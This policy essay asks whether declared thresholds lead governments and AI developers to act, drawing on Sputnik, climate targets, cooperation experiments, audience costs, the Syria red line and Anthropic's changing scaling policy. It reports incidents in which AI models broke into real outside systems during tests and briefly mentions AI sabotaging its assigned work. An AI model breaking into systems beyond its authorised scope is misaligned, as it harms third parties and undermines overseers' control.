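In *More Than Science and Sputnik*, Wayne Urban shows that the education law's main sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama, had wanted federal money for education long before Sputnik. The launch let them present it as a defense measure. Yanek Mieczkowski argues in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* that the public was calmer at first than is commonly believed, and that politicians and the press did much to build up the alarm. President Eisenhower said that the satellite didn't raise his apprehensions "one iota." Lyndon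 Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings after an aide advised him that the issue could make him president.

Sputnik is hard to place in the argument about formats and events because it was both a sudden shock and a clear milestone, though nobody was hurt. Whether a country had put a satellite into orbit was a yes-or-no question, and both superpowers had announced in 1955 that they intended to do it. A supporter of a bright line for AI can fairly cite Sputnik as a case where crossing the line was itself the event. But crossing it led to quick action because Hill and Elliott had a policy ready and Johnson had a political reason to draw attention to it.

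Arguing from famous cases can also be misleading. Something dramatic has happened before almost any law, so a historian who starts from the law will nearly always find an event to explain it. Events that led nowhere are easier to forget. After a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, most Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers, but a bill to require them failed in the Senate.

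Support for regulating AI rose among local US officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 the following year. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. Officials could try ChatGPT for themselves, and no one had declared in advance that its release would be significant.

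Legislators also became more interested in AI, but laws followed more slowly. Members of Congress proposed 88 bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023, but passed no comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, and 14 became law. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences on officials' opinions in the same period.

Not everyone is so careful about causes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) lists what followed the expert warnings of 2023, including an executive order from President Biden, an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, and a network of government AI safety institutes. It concludes that fear of losing control of AI is a "concrete driver of state policy." That may be right, but ChatGPT could have prompted both the warnings and the policies. The order of events can rule out a cause that came too late, but it can't decide between causes that all came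 in time. (President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so whatever drove that policy didn't last.)

### The American record in 2026

The same caution applies to 2026, the closest thing yet to a test of all three accounts. If governments respond to a clear milestone, they should have acted after OpenAI announced in September that it had built its automated research intern. If they respond to accumulating measurements, they should have acted after companies published their figures, and if they respond to incidents and elections, they should have acted after those.

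Some policy came before all of these. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 by June, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) listed it among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. The governor signed it in July. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. Also in June, President Trump issued an executive order that Amodei describes as an incremental move toward a greater role for government. Both the law and the order came before OpenAI's announcement in September, so the announcement can't explain them.

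Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed a similar case. These incidents fit Birkland's definition well because they were sudden and rare and suggested that worse could follow.

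On September 29, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Both the incidents and OpenAI's milestone were already public, so the timing doesn't show which prompted the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Those measures fit a worry about companies being unable to control their models more than one about AI automating research, which slightly suggests that the incidents mattered more. But Illinois had already chosen audits, and the White House may have adopted an existing solution, as Kingdon would expect.

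Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. These are the nearby harms that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about, and none of them is a research milestone. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but noted that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. Legislators can learn from those groups' results even if most voters weren't voting on AI.

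By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

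The election can't have started all of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* shows that in mid-October, more than two weeks before the vote, safety advocates were already comparing Anthropic's draft with a stronger bill before Congress. The SAFE AI Act's provisions point to more than one worry. The act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as the companies that the models broke into over the summer. It would also respond to acceleration by letting the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. These provisions are only indirect evidence of motive, since drafters borrow from one another and add clauses to win support.

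Amodei, whose company wrote one of the competing drafts, has explained why he changed his mind. Until early 2026, Anthropic mostly asked for transparency, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a law written too early might have missed them. He now wants the government to test frontier models and block unsafe ones, much as it does with aircraft. His main reason is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he writes, "scrambled" cybersecurity and put the risks beyond doubt. He already had a policy ready, and he was reacting to a demonstration rather than to a line declared in advance or a table of indicators. He also runs a company that would have to follow the law, so he may have reasons he hasn't given.

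The account based on events fits this record best of the three. There is little sign that OpenAI's announcement prompted any of it. But the announcement was a weak test of whether a bright line leads governments to act, because the company set its own goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, and no government had promised to act if it did. The published measurements may have mattered more than the dates suggest, by persuading the specialists who drafted the bills.

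The window has not yet produced a federal law either. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and President Trump would still have to sign whatever it passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, while the runaway scenario takes 17 months. Even if the new Congress passed the act in its first week, those measures would not begin until July 2028.

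## Whether a known threshold helps parties act together

A US law can't bind a developer in China, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Supporters of a public threshold say it would let such rivals slow down together. Economists have tested a version of this claim by paying students to avoid an imaginary disaster. Most groups succeeded when they knew the exact threshold for the disaster, and nearly all failed when they didn't. It is less clear whether a threshold chosen by politicians has the same effect, and the best evidence comes from thirty years of argument over limits on global warming.

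### When one chip decides everything

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had 11 euros to spend on up to 20 poker chips for a common project. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost 1 euro each. Each member of the group received 5 cents for every chip anyone gave. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, each member lost 15 euros. Before giving, the students proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, but the pledges weren't binding.

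An equal share of 150 is 15 chips, which costs 6 euros (1 euro for the ten cheap chips and 5 for the rest). If a student expects the other nine to give 135 chips, giving 14 instead of 15 would save 95 cents, after subtracting the lost 5-cent bonus, but lose the student 15 euros. Giving nothing would save a little over 5 euros and lose the same 15. So nobody gains by giving less as long as the others give their share. But if nobody else gives, there is no point in giving either. The group therefore has a *coordination problem*, in which its members only have to settle on the good outcome together.

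Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the group has already given 160. One more chip has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the disaster. On average it saves its giver 15 cents and earns the 5-cent bonus, but it costs 1 euro. The same chip is worth 20 cents to each of the ten people in the group, or 2 euros in total. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if all gave, but each person does better by holding back.

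Purely selfish students would give nothing, even though the first ten chips cost each of them so little. If everyone gave those ten, the total of 100 chips would still not give the group any real chance, so a student who held back a cheap chip would save 10 cents and lose only the 5-cent bonus. By giving nothing, each student would end up 4 euros down, whereas each would have finished 10 euros up if they had all given everything.

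Real students gave more than that, but still too little when the threshold was uncertain. Eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, and none did when they didn't. With the uncertain threshold, the average group gave 77 chips. The most any group gave was 107, which gave it a 7 percent chance of avoiding the disaster.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop the students from cooperating. When they knew the threshold but could lose anything from 10 to 20 euros, all ten groups avoided the disaster. Even the smallest possible loss was worse than paying 6 euros.

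With a known threshold, 98 percent of students gave at least as much as they had pledged, while 82 percent gave less than they had pledged when the threshold was uncertain. The groups with the uncertain threshold proposed a higher average total, 166 chips, but gave less than half of it. Two groups with a known threshold failed to reach it, in each case because one student gave far less than promised.

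### How much uncertainty is too much

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) worked out where behavior ought to change. An expensive chip costs its giver 95 cents after the bonus. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, one more chip within that range saves its giver 15/*R* euros on average. Giving therefore pays, provided the others give too, when

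15/*R* ≥ 0.95, or *R* ≤ 15.8.

They ran three more versions of the game, with ranges on both sides of that figure, and compared them with the two from 2012. Each version had ten groups.

| Threshold (chips) | Average saving to the giver from one more chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Average group total | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 euros, if it is the last one needed | 8 | 151 | 98% |
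| 145 to 155 | 1.50 euros | 4 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0.75 euros | 0 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0.50 euros | 0 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0.15 euros | 0 | 77 | 18% |

Outcomes change where the formula predicts, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised giving by half, but no group reached the bottom of the range, which was 140 chips. The group that gave the most contributed 139.

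In practice, people would probably learn more about a danger as they got closer to it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this with 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six played ten rounds, at first knowing only that the threshold lay between 0 and 240 dollars. Halfway through, some groups were unexpectedly told that it lay between 84 and 156 dollars, and others that it lay between 108 and 132.

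The vaguer warning had no detectable effect. Groups that received it had an average 38 percent chance of escaping disaster, compared with 42 percent for groups that got no warning and 90 percent for groups that had known the threshold all along. The sharper warning raised giving to about the level of the groups that had always known the threshold. It also raised the chance of escape to 61 percent, though with ten groups in each version that difference could be luck. Even with the sharper warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. A group would have been completely safe if each player had given a total of 22 dollars instead of 20, but only two of the ten groups gave that much.

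This suggests that better indicators alone may not bring rivals together. Evaluators could greatly reduce the uncertainty about dangerous AI, and each developer might still think that one more step is probably safe. But Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups facing an uncertain threshold gave more than groups facing none, so even an uncertain threshold can help.

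The figure of 15.8 chips depends on how much the players stand to lose. If the disaster had cost each student 95 euros, then by the same formula selfish players could have coordinated even if the threshold could have been anywhere from 100 to 200. These experiments didn't test a loss that large, but the point matters for AI because some of the people involved expect a disaster far worse than anything they would lose by waiting.

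### A line that people draw

The main objection to applying these results to a declared line is that the students faced a real threshold. If they fell short, the experimenters took the money, whatever the group had agreed. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, wrote that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe," but nature does not enforce a number that diplomats have picked. If the students had declared 150 the limit while the true threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the 150th chip would still have been worth only 20 cents to the person paying a euro for it.

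The Australian game came close to testing this. Each group's official target was the average of its players' proposals, so every group had a declared line. Groups that got no warning, or only the vaguer one, pledged less than their target and then gave less than they had pledged. Groups that got the sharper warning gave about what they had proposed. Climate negotiators may never get a warning that sharp. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold can never fall to near zero, because too much is unknown about what causes abrupt change.

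An agreed number may still give parties a point to coordinate on, like Schelling's information booth. The German results offer some support for this, since more than half the students gave exactly 15 chips when the threshold was 150. But Schelling's strangers both wanted to meet, while each student in the uncertain game wanted to keep his or her own money and have the others pay, and a meeting point doesn't help much with that conflict.

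A penalty can remove the incentive to cheat even if the threshold remains uncertain. Suppose the students facing the 100-to-200 range had agreed that anyone who gave fewer than 20 chips would pay a fine of 9 euros. If the other nine give everything, the most profitable way to cheat is to give only the ten cheap chips. The cheat keeps 10 euros, loses 50 cents in bonuses, and takes on a 10 percent risk of losing 15 euros, for an average gain of 8 euros. The fine turns that gain into a loss of 1 euro, so giving everything is worthwhile as long as the others do it too.

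Barrett and Dannenberg give the ozone treaty as a real case. Its members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country that expected the others to join had good reason to join as well. People chose both the treaty's limits and its trade penalty.

### The quarrel over 2 °C

Climate negotiators had a numerical limit but no such penalty. A German government advisory council proposed in 1995 that warming should stay within 2 °C of the preindustrial level, and the European Union adopted the limit in 2005. Governments described it as "the scientific view" in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, although scientists had proposed many different thresholds and were sure of none. The UN climate talks adopted the limit in 2010. Countries made voluntary pledges that Barrett and Dannenberg judged almost certain to miss the target. The students in their experiment behaved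 in roughly the same way when they didn't know the threshold.

In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, called in *Nature* for governments to drop the 2 °C warming goal. They thought it was unattainable. Worse, they wrote, because it sounded firm and concerned the future, it had "allowed politicians to pretend that they are organizing for action" (UC San Diego, *'Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal'*). Kennel objected that a temperature goal doesn't tell any country what to do, so diplomats who negotiate one "do not know what they are signing up to" (Phys.org, *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'*, 2014).

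In Eco-Business' *Ditch UN temperature target for global warming, study says*, Victor and Kennel call for replacing the target with a set of vital signs for the planet, much as doctors check blood pressure, heart rate and body mass as well as temperature. Their suggestions included the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, the heat stored in the oceans, and an index of the risk from extreme weather.

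In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) answered that there can't be many long-term global goals. He argued that governments need a single indicator to judge their efforts against, and that most of the harms depend on temperature. He found it odd to complain that global temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year and then propose an index of extreme events, which are much harder to track because they are rare. In response to the claim that the 2 °C goal was "unattainable," he cited an estimate by the UN's climate science panel that meeting it would slow growth in consumption from, say, 2 percent a year to 1.94. He thought Victor and Kennel might well be right if they meant that politicians wouldn't take the necessary steps, but that they should say so.

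Rahmstorf also argued that the goal should be a temperature and not a concentration of carbon dioxide. Plausible estimates of how much warming a given concentration would cause differed by a factor of three, so a limit on concentration might need renegotiating every time the science improved. With a limit on temperature, governments could keep the goal and adjust only their plans for emissions. He didn't object to adding vital signs, such as the planetary boundaries, but he feared that replacing the goal a year before the Paris summit would set the talks back by years.

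Governments kept the goal, so nobody knows whether Kennel was right about the delay. In Paris in 2015 they reaffirmed the limit of "well below" 2 °C and added that they would pursue efforts to stop at 1.5 °C. They also let each country decide its own contribution, which was what Kennel had complained about. In terms of the game, they agreed on a total but not on who would give 15 chips.

The goal may still have done some good. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the latest climate summit, notes that some projections before Paris put warming above 4 °C, while countries' current plans would lead to about 2.6 °C if carried out. In that text, diplomats were assessing their own treaty, and solar power would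 have become cheaper without the goal. Still, if an uncertain threshold works better than none but worse than a known one, we would expect growth in emissions to slow without stopping.

### Approaching 1.5 °C from above

The 1.5 °C limit became more prominent after October 2018, when the UN's climate science panel reported that warming would probably reach that level between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Newspapers used the early end of the range and announced that the world had twelve years left. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, accept that this created urgency. The deadline alarmed the public in a way that temperatures and tons of carbon never had. School strikes spread around the world, and Britain's parliament declared a climate emergency.

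Asayama and colleagues expected the clock to lead politicians to seek an extension, as people facing tight deadlines tend to do. Politicians could easily get one by defining success as eventually bringing the temperature back to 1.5 °C, instead of never going above it, and so avoid appearing to have failed. The researchers also warned that the clock suggested disaster would come suddenly, while most of the damage from climate change was likely to be gradual and intermittent. If the deadline passed and civilization was still there, people might stop believing climate scientists.

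In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025) still called a breach of the 1.5 °C limit likely within a decade. On September 2, 2026, the agency reported that warming would pass 1.5 °C within the next few years, from about 1.4 °C now. According to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5°C and must now remove carbon*, this was the first time the agency had called staying below the limit impossible instead of unlikely. The agency's director, Inger Andersen, said in *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (Borenstein, 2026) that "1.5 target is still the goal," but that the world now had to approach it from above. In the most optimistic scenario, temperatures peak at about 1.8 °C around the middle of the century and fall back by its end.

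That is close to what Asayama and colleagues had predicted. It is also reasonable to want, because a peak of 1.8 °C would do much less damage than one of 2.6 °C, and the climate scientist Andrew Weaver told Borenstein that 1.5 °C had never been "some magical climate cliff." But if governments can pass a limit and still claim to pursue it, it is no longer a clear line. Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, has written that the goal "painted the world into a dangerous corner," and told Grist that it was always impossible or very nearly so.

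Governments also had no plan for crossing 1.5 °C. "None of our plans are prepared for that," said Debra Roberts, who helped write the UN report, in The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026). Even the most optimistic path requires countries to cut emissions by 45 percent from 2025 to 2035, but their pledges add up to 11 to 15 percent. At the November summit in Turkey, the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the main pact because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The summit could have failed for many reasons, and around 80 countries did sign a separate target for electrification, but so far there is no sign that the news about 1.5 °C pushed governments to act together. On the day the UN report came out, Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics worried that it could be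 "a call to apathy rather than a call to arms," as quoted in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026).

### What rival AI developers could copy

AI developers deciding whether to slow down are more like the students with the uncertain threshold. Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities his proposed limit on loss would hold back, and declaring 0.70 the limit wouldn't make the next model any more likely to cause a disaster. Each company could still reason that its next model is probably safe and that its rivals will continue whatever it does.

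A developer that thinks losing control of AI would ruin everyone, itself included, has reason to hold back even when the danger point is very uncertain, as students with 95 euros to lose would have had. But a developer could also lose far more than a few euros by holding back, since a rival that keeps going may win the market or give its country a military lead, whereas the game had no prize for coming first. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster was harmless in the laboratory only because every possible loss was worth avoiding, and some developers and governments don't believe this is true of AI.

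An AI limit would be easier to keep than 2 °C in one respect. Every country contributes to total warming, so each can blame the others for it. A rule that nobody trains a model below a certain loss gives every company the same duty, and an inspector could check each one separately. But Rahmstorf's argument about carbon dioxide counts against a limit on loss. Loss is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and an even less direct measure of the harm it might cause, so negotiators would probably have to renegotiate the number as they learned more. A limit on a dangerous ability would last longer, but the ability would be harder to measure than loss.

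Inspection matters because a single cheat was enough to make a group fail even when everyone knew the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) starts his plan for slowing AI down with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, and he commits Anthropic to this whatever its competitors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He notes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. The last step, an agreement with authoritarian governments, depends on whether each side can verify that the other is complying.

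Evaluators can detect cheating, but governments would need something like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions to make it unprofitable. Members could, for example, refuse to sell advanced chips to developers outside the agreement or to buy AI services from them. This would work only if members controlled enough of the chips and customers that exclusion would hurt developers more than slowing down, which would be hard to arrange without both the United States and China.

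Governments would also have to agree on the penalty before anyone reached the limit, because crossing it might be irreversible. If warming passed 1.5 °C, climate negotiators could still plan to bring it back down. Developers who trained a model they couldn't control might never regain control, and the surest way to find out where that point lies is to keep training stronger models, which risks crossing it.

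## Whether a declared line binds those who drew it

A penalty agreed in advance works only if governments are still willing to impose it when a developer reaches the limit. By then the developer may have spent billions of dollars on its model, and the officials who set the limit may have changed their minds or left office. A rule's *commitment value* is how much announcing it now makes its author more likely to follow it later. Supporters of a bright line often assume that a clear public line has high commitment value.

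### Why sensible plans come undone

A government can abandon a good plan without being weak or foolish. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government announces that it won't pay for dams there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes sensible, so the government pays for the dams. People expect this, so they build. Economists call the problem *time inconsistency*, because the plan that is best today is no longer best when the government has to carry it out.

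The same could happen with AI. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model whose developer can't monitor it properly. One developer neglects monitoring and trains a model that is already finding new medicines by the time regulators inspect it. Blocking the model would now deprive patients of new medicines, so officials may prefer to let it run and demand better monitoring next time. Developers who expect this have little reason to spend money on monitoring.

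Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are simple enough for everyone to see when a government departs from them, and hard to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. Simplicity favors one clear line over many indicators, but a delay would help bind a government to either.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie studied a similar problem within a single person. People and animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and the value drops most steeply when the reward is close. A common formula is

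value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay),

where *k* measures impatience. Take a very impatient person with a *k* of 1 per day, who can have $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 13. On day 0 the $50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the $100 is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so this person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 10 the $50 is worth 50 and the $100 only 25, so the plan collapses. Most people are far more patient than this, but their preferences can reverse in the same way.

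In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie argues that people resist temptation with personal rules, which make each choice a precedent for later ones. A drinker who gives in today has reason to expect to give in tomorrow. But a rule only works if people can tell when they have broken it. Breaking "no alcohol" is easy to recognize, whereas "drink in moderation" leaves room for an exception on a birthday and another after a hard week. Overeaters have a harder time because they can't give up food.

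A government that resolves to act when its AI dashboard looks bad overall can treat every quarter as a special case, just as someone who resolves to drink moderately can treat every occasion as one. But Ainslie warns that clear rules can make people rigid, and that one lapse can destroy a person's confidence in the whole rule. If legislators ignored the first AI milestone they had promised to act on, they would probably find the second easier to ignore.

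### What backing down costs

A government, unlike the drinker, makes its promises in front of other people. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon asked why anyone should believe a leader's threat in a crisis, given that every leader has a reason to bluff. He argued that a public threat creates an *audience cost*, the political penalty for publicly backing down. The penalty makes the leader less willing to back down, and the other side knows this. In Fearon's model the penalty grows as the crisis escalates, and he suggested that democratic leaders can make more believable threats because they answer to voters.

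A small model shows what this could mean for an AI warning. A leader who has promised to act when AI crosses a line does so if

*B* + *p* × *A* > *C*.

Here *B* is the benefit the leader sees in acting, *A* is the penalty for backing down, *p* is the probability that people notice the broken promise, and *C* is the downside of acting, such as angry companies and lost investment. In the invented cases below, *C* is always 10 and *A* is 8.

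| Case | Benefit the leader sees | Chance that people notice | Benefit plus expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 6 | | 6 | Waits |
| Clear line | 6 | 0.9 | 13.2 | Acts |
| Vague promise | 6 | 0.3 | 8.4 | Waits |
| Clear line in the wrong place | 1 | 0.9 | 8.2 | Waits |

Without a promise the leader waits, because acting would gain the leader 6 and lose the leader 10. The public might still want the leader to act, since the 6 counts only the leader's own gain that year and the benefit to everyone else could be much larger. A promise changes the leader's decision only if people have at least an even chance of noticing when it is broken, which they do if the promise sets a clear line but not if it is vague.

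In the last case, AI has crossed the line but seems harmless, much as it did when an automated system got a paper through peer review. The leader sees a benefit of only 1 and breaks the promise even when it is clear. To make the leader keep it, the penalty would have to be above 10, and the leader would then give up 10 for a benefit of 1. So however clear the line is, if it is in the wrong place, a moderate penalty won't make the leader keep the promise, and a severe one will force the government into a mistake.

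### A penalty with an excuse attached

Researchers have used surveys to measure the penalty for backing down. For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz told more than a thousand American adults about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbor. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In the second, the president threatened to push the invaders back but never sent troops. About half of those who read the second version disapproved of how the president handled the crisis, compared with about a third of those who read the first. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and among politically active people.

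Voters do punish broken promises, at least in a survey, but the gap was only about 16 percentage points. The subject was also much easier to picture than AI research automation, and respondents didn't have to weigh the empty threat against jobs, taxes or other issues that decide elections.

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz used a similar story, but some people also read that the president had received new information and had concluded that intervening was no longer in the country's interest. This explanation made the penalty for backing down much smaller. That reaction is reasonable, since voters should want a leader who learns that a war would be a mistake to stay out of it.

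The excuse of new information is also a problem for anyone who hopes to bind a government with a dashboard, because a dashboard supplies new information every quarter. A leader who wants to back away from a clear line has to find new information, perhaps by commissioning a study, whereas on a dashboard some figure has usually improved since the promise. If the excuse halves the penalty in the model from 8 to 4, the leader with the clear line compares 6 + 0.9 × 4, or 9.6, with a cost of 10, and waits.

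Governments could keep the information and still limit the excuses by listing in advance which findings would justify not acting. For example, if they accepted only an outside evaluator's confirmation that monitoring had caught up, a fall in incidents wouldn't release anyone from the promise. Governments could still learn from new evidence, but only the kinds they had agreed were relevant before seeing the figures.

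Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that the penalty matters much outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), they studied actual crises and found that leaders rarely make a threat clear enough to trap themselves, because they want to keep their options open. Voters also care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Voters who want their country to fight will punish a leader who stays out, whether or not the leader made a threat, and those who don't want to fight will forgive a broken one.

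Their first finding is open to another interpretation. Leaders may avoid clear threats because they expect a heavy penalty, in which case historians would see few penalties even if the penalty were large. This still leaves a problem for someone who wants a government to draw a clear line on AI, because a small penalty won't make the line binding and a large one will make leaders try not to draw it. The finding about voters is harder to dismiss, because it means that a line on AI would get much of its force from whether people wanted the government to act anyway.

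### The red line in Syria

The best-known recent test of a public line began at a press conference on August 20, 2012, during the Syrian civil war. Asked about Syria's chemical weapons, President Obama said that a red line for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized." He said that would change his calculus and that there would be enormous consequences, but he didn't say how many weapons it would take or what the consequences would be.

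The vagueness soon mattered. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria's government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, but it wanted more evidence before acting. In June it said it was now confident, estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised military support to the rebels, which few people regarded as the "enormous consequences" it had threatened.

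On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died, though other estimates were lower. After that nobody could say that only a few weapons were involved. Obama prepared to launch missiles, but Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and on August 31 he announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. Polls showed that far more Americans opposed the strikes than supported them, and he seemed likely to lose the vote. "I didn't set a red line," he told reporters on September 4. "The world set a red line." He meant the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

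Congress never held that vote. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the United States and Russia agreed on a plan on September 14. By the following June, Syria had handed over the last of the roughly 1,300 tons it had declared.

Critics see a broken promise that damaged American credibility. In *The Obama Doctrine* (2016), Jeffrey Goldberg reports that Hillary Clinton, Obama's former secretary of state, said privately that a president who says he will strike has to strike. Obama told Goldberg he was very proud of his decision not to strike. His defenders argue that the threat worked because it eliminated far more chemical weapons than missiles could have destroyed. But it did not eliminate all of them. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and within days President Trump, who had made no such promise himself, fired 59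 missiles at a Syrian air base.

Both readings leave out the voters, who behaved much as Snyder and Borghard would expect. Everyone noticed that Obama hadn't carried out the strikes, so in the model *p* was close to 1. But most voters hadn't wanted him to, and the anger came mainly from politicians, allies and foreign policy specialists. The red line probably did make it harder for him to ignore the August attack, although an attack on that scale might have forced a decision anyway. It did not determine what he decided, because he had drawn something close to a bright line without specifying a response. When Syria crossed it, he had to work one out in public in ten days.

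### How Anthropic redrew its own threshold

AI developers began drawing lines for themselves in 2023. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. For more than two years the policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. People often compared this commitment to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens.

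The policy did make Anthropic act at least once. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed those safeguards so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company said the danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's protections, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. That may be true, but the timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the coming release prompted the change.

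Anthropic has moved its line for AI research automation more often. The table draws on the changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on its update page.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and adapt into a "checkpoint" for further testing, and added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development | At the level first chosen, self-copying didn't call for stronger safeguards |
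| March 2025 | It split the research threshold into two levels: doing all the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which safeguards each level required |
| February 2026 | It rewrote the policy and stopped promising to meet the strictest standards whatever competitors did | If careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace |
| April 2026 | It specified that AI progress itself has to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough | Readers had found the wording unclear |
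| July 2026 | It excluded cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | Such a trend might continue without accelerating |

The February rewrite came as Anthropic's models neared the lower of the two research thresholds. On February 10 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published the new policy two weeks later. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research work, but it requires regular reports on the main risk the old threshold addressed, that AI systems might sabotage the work people give them.

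The remaining threshold is more precise. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, the effective scale of their models grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

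Critics see Anthropic weakening its commitments as the dangers they were meant to guard against get closer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments convincing. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He still credits the policy with achievements such as getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks and inspiring parts of the California and New York laws. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, likewise contrast the new policy with the old one's commitment to pause.

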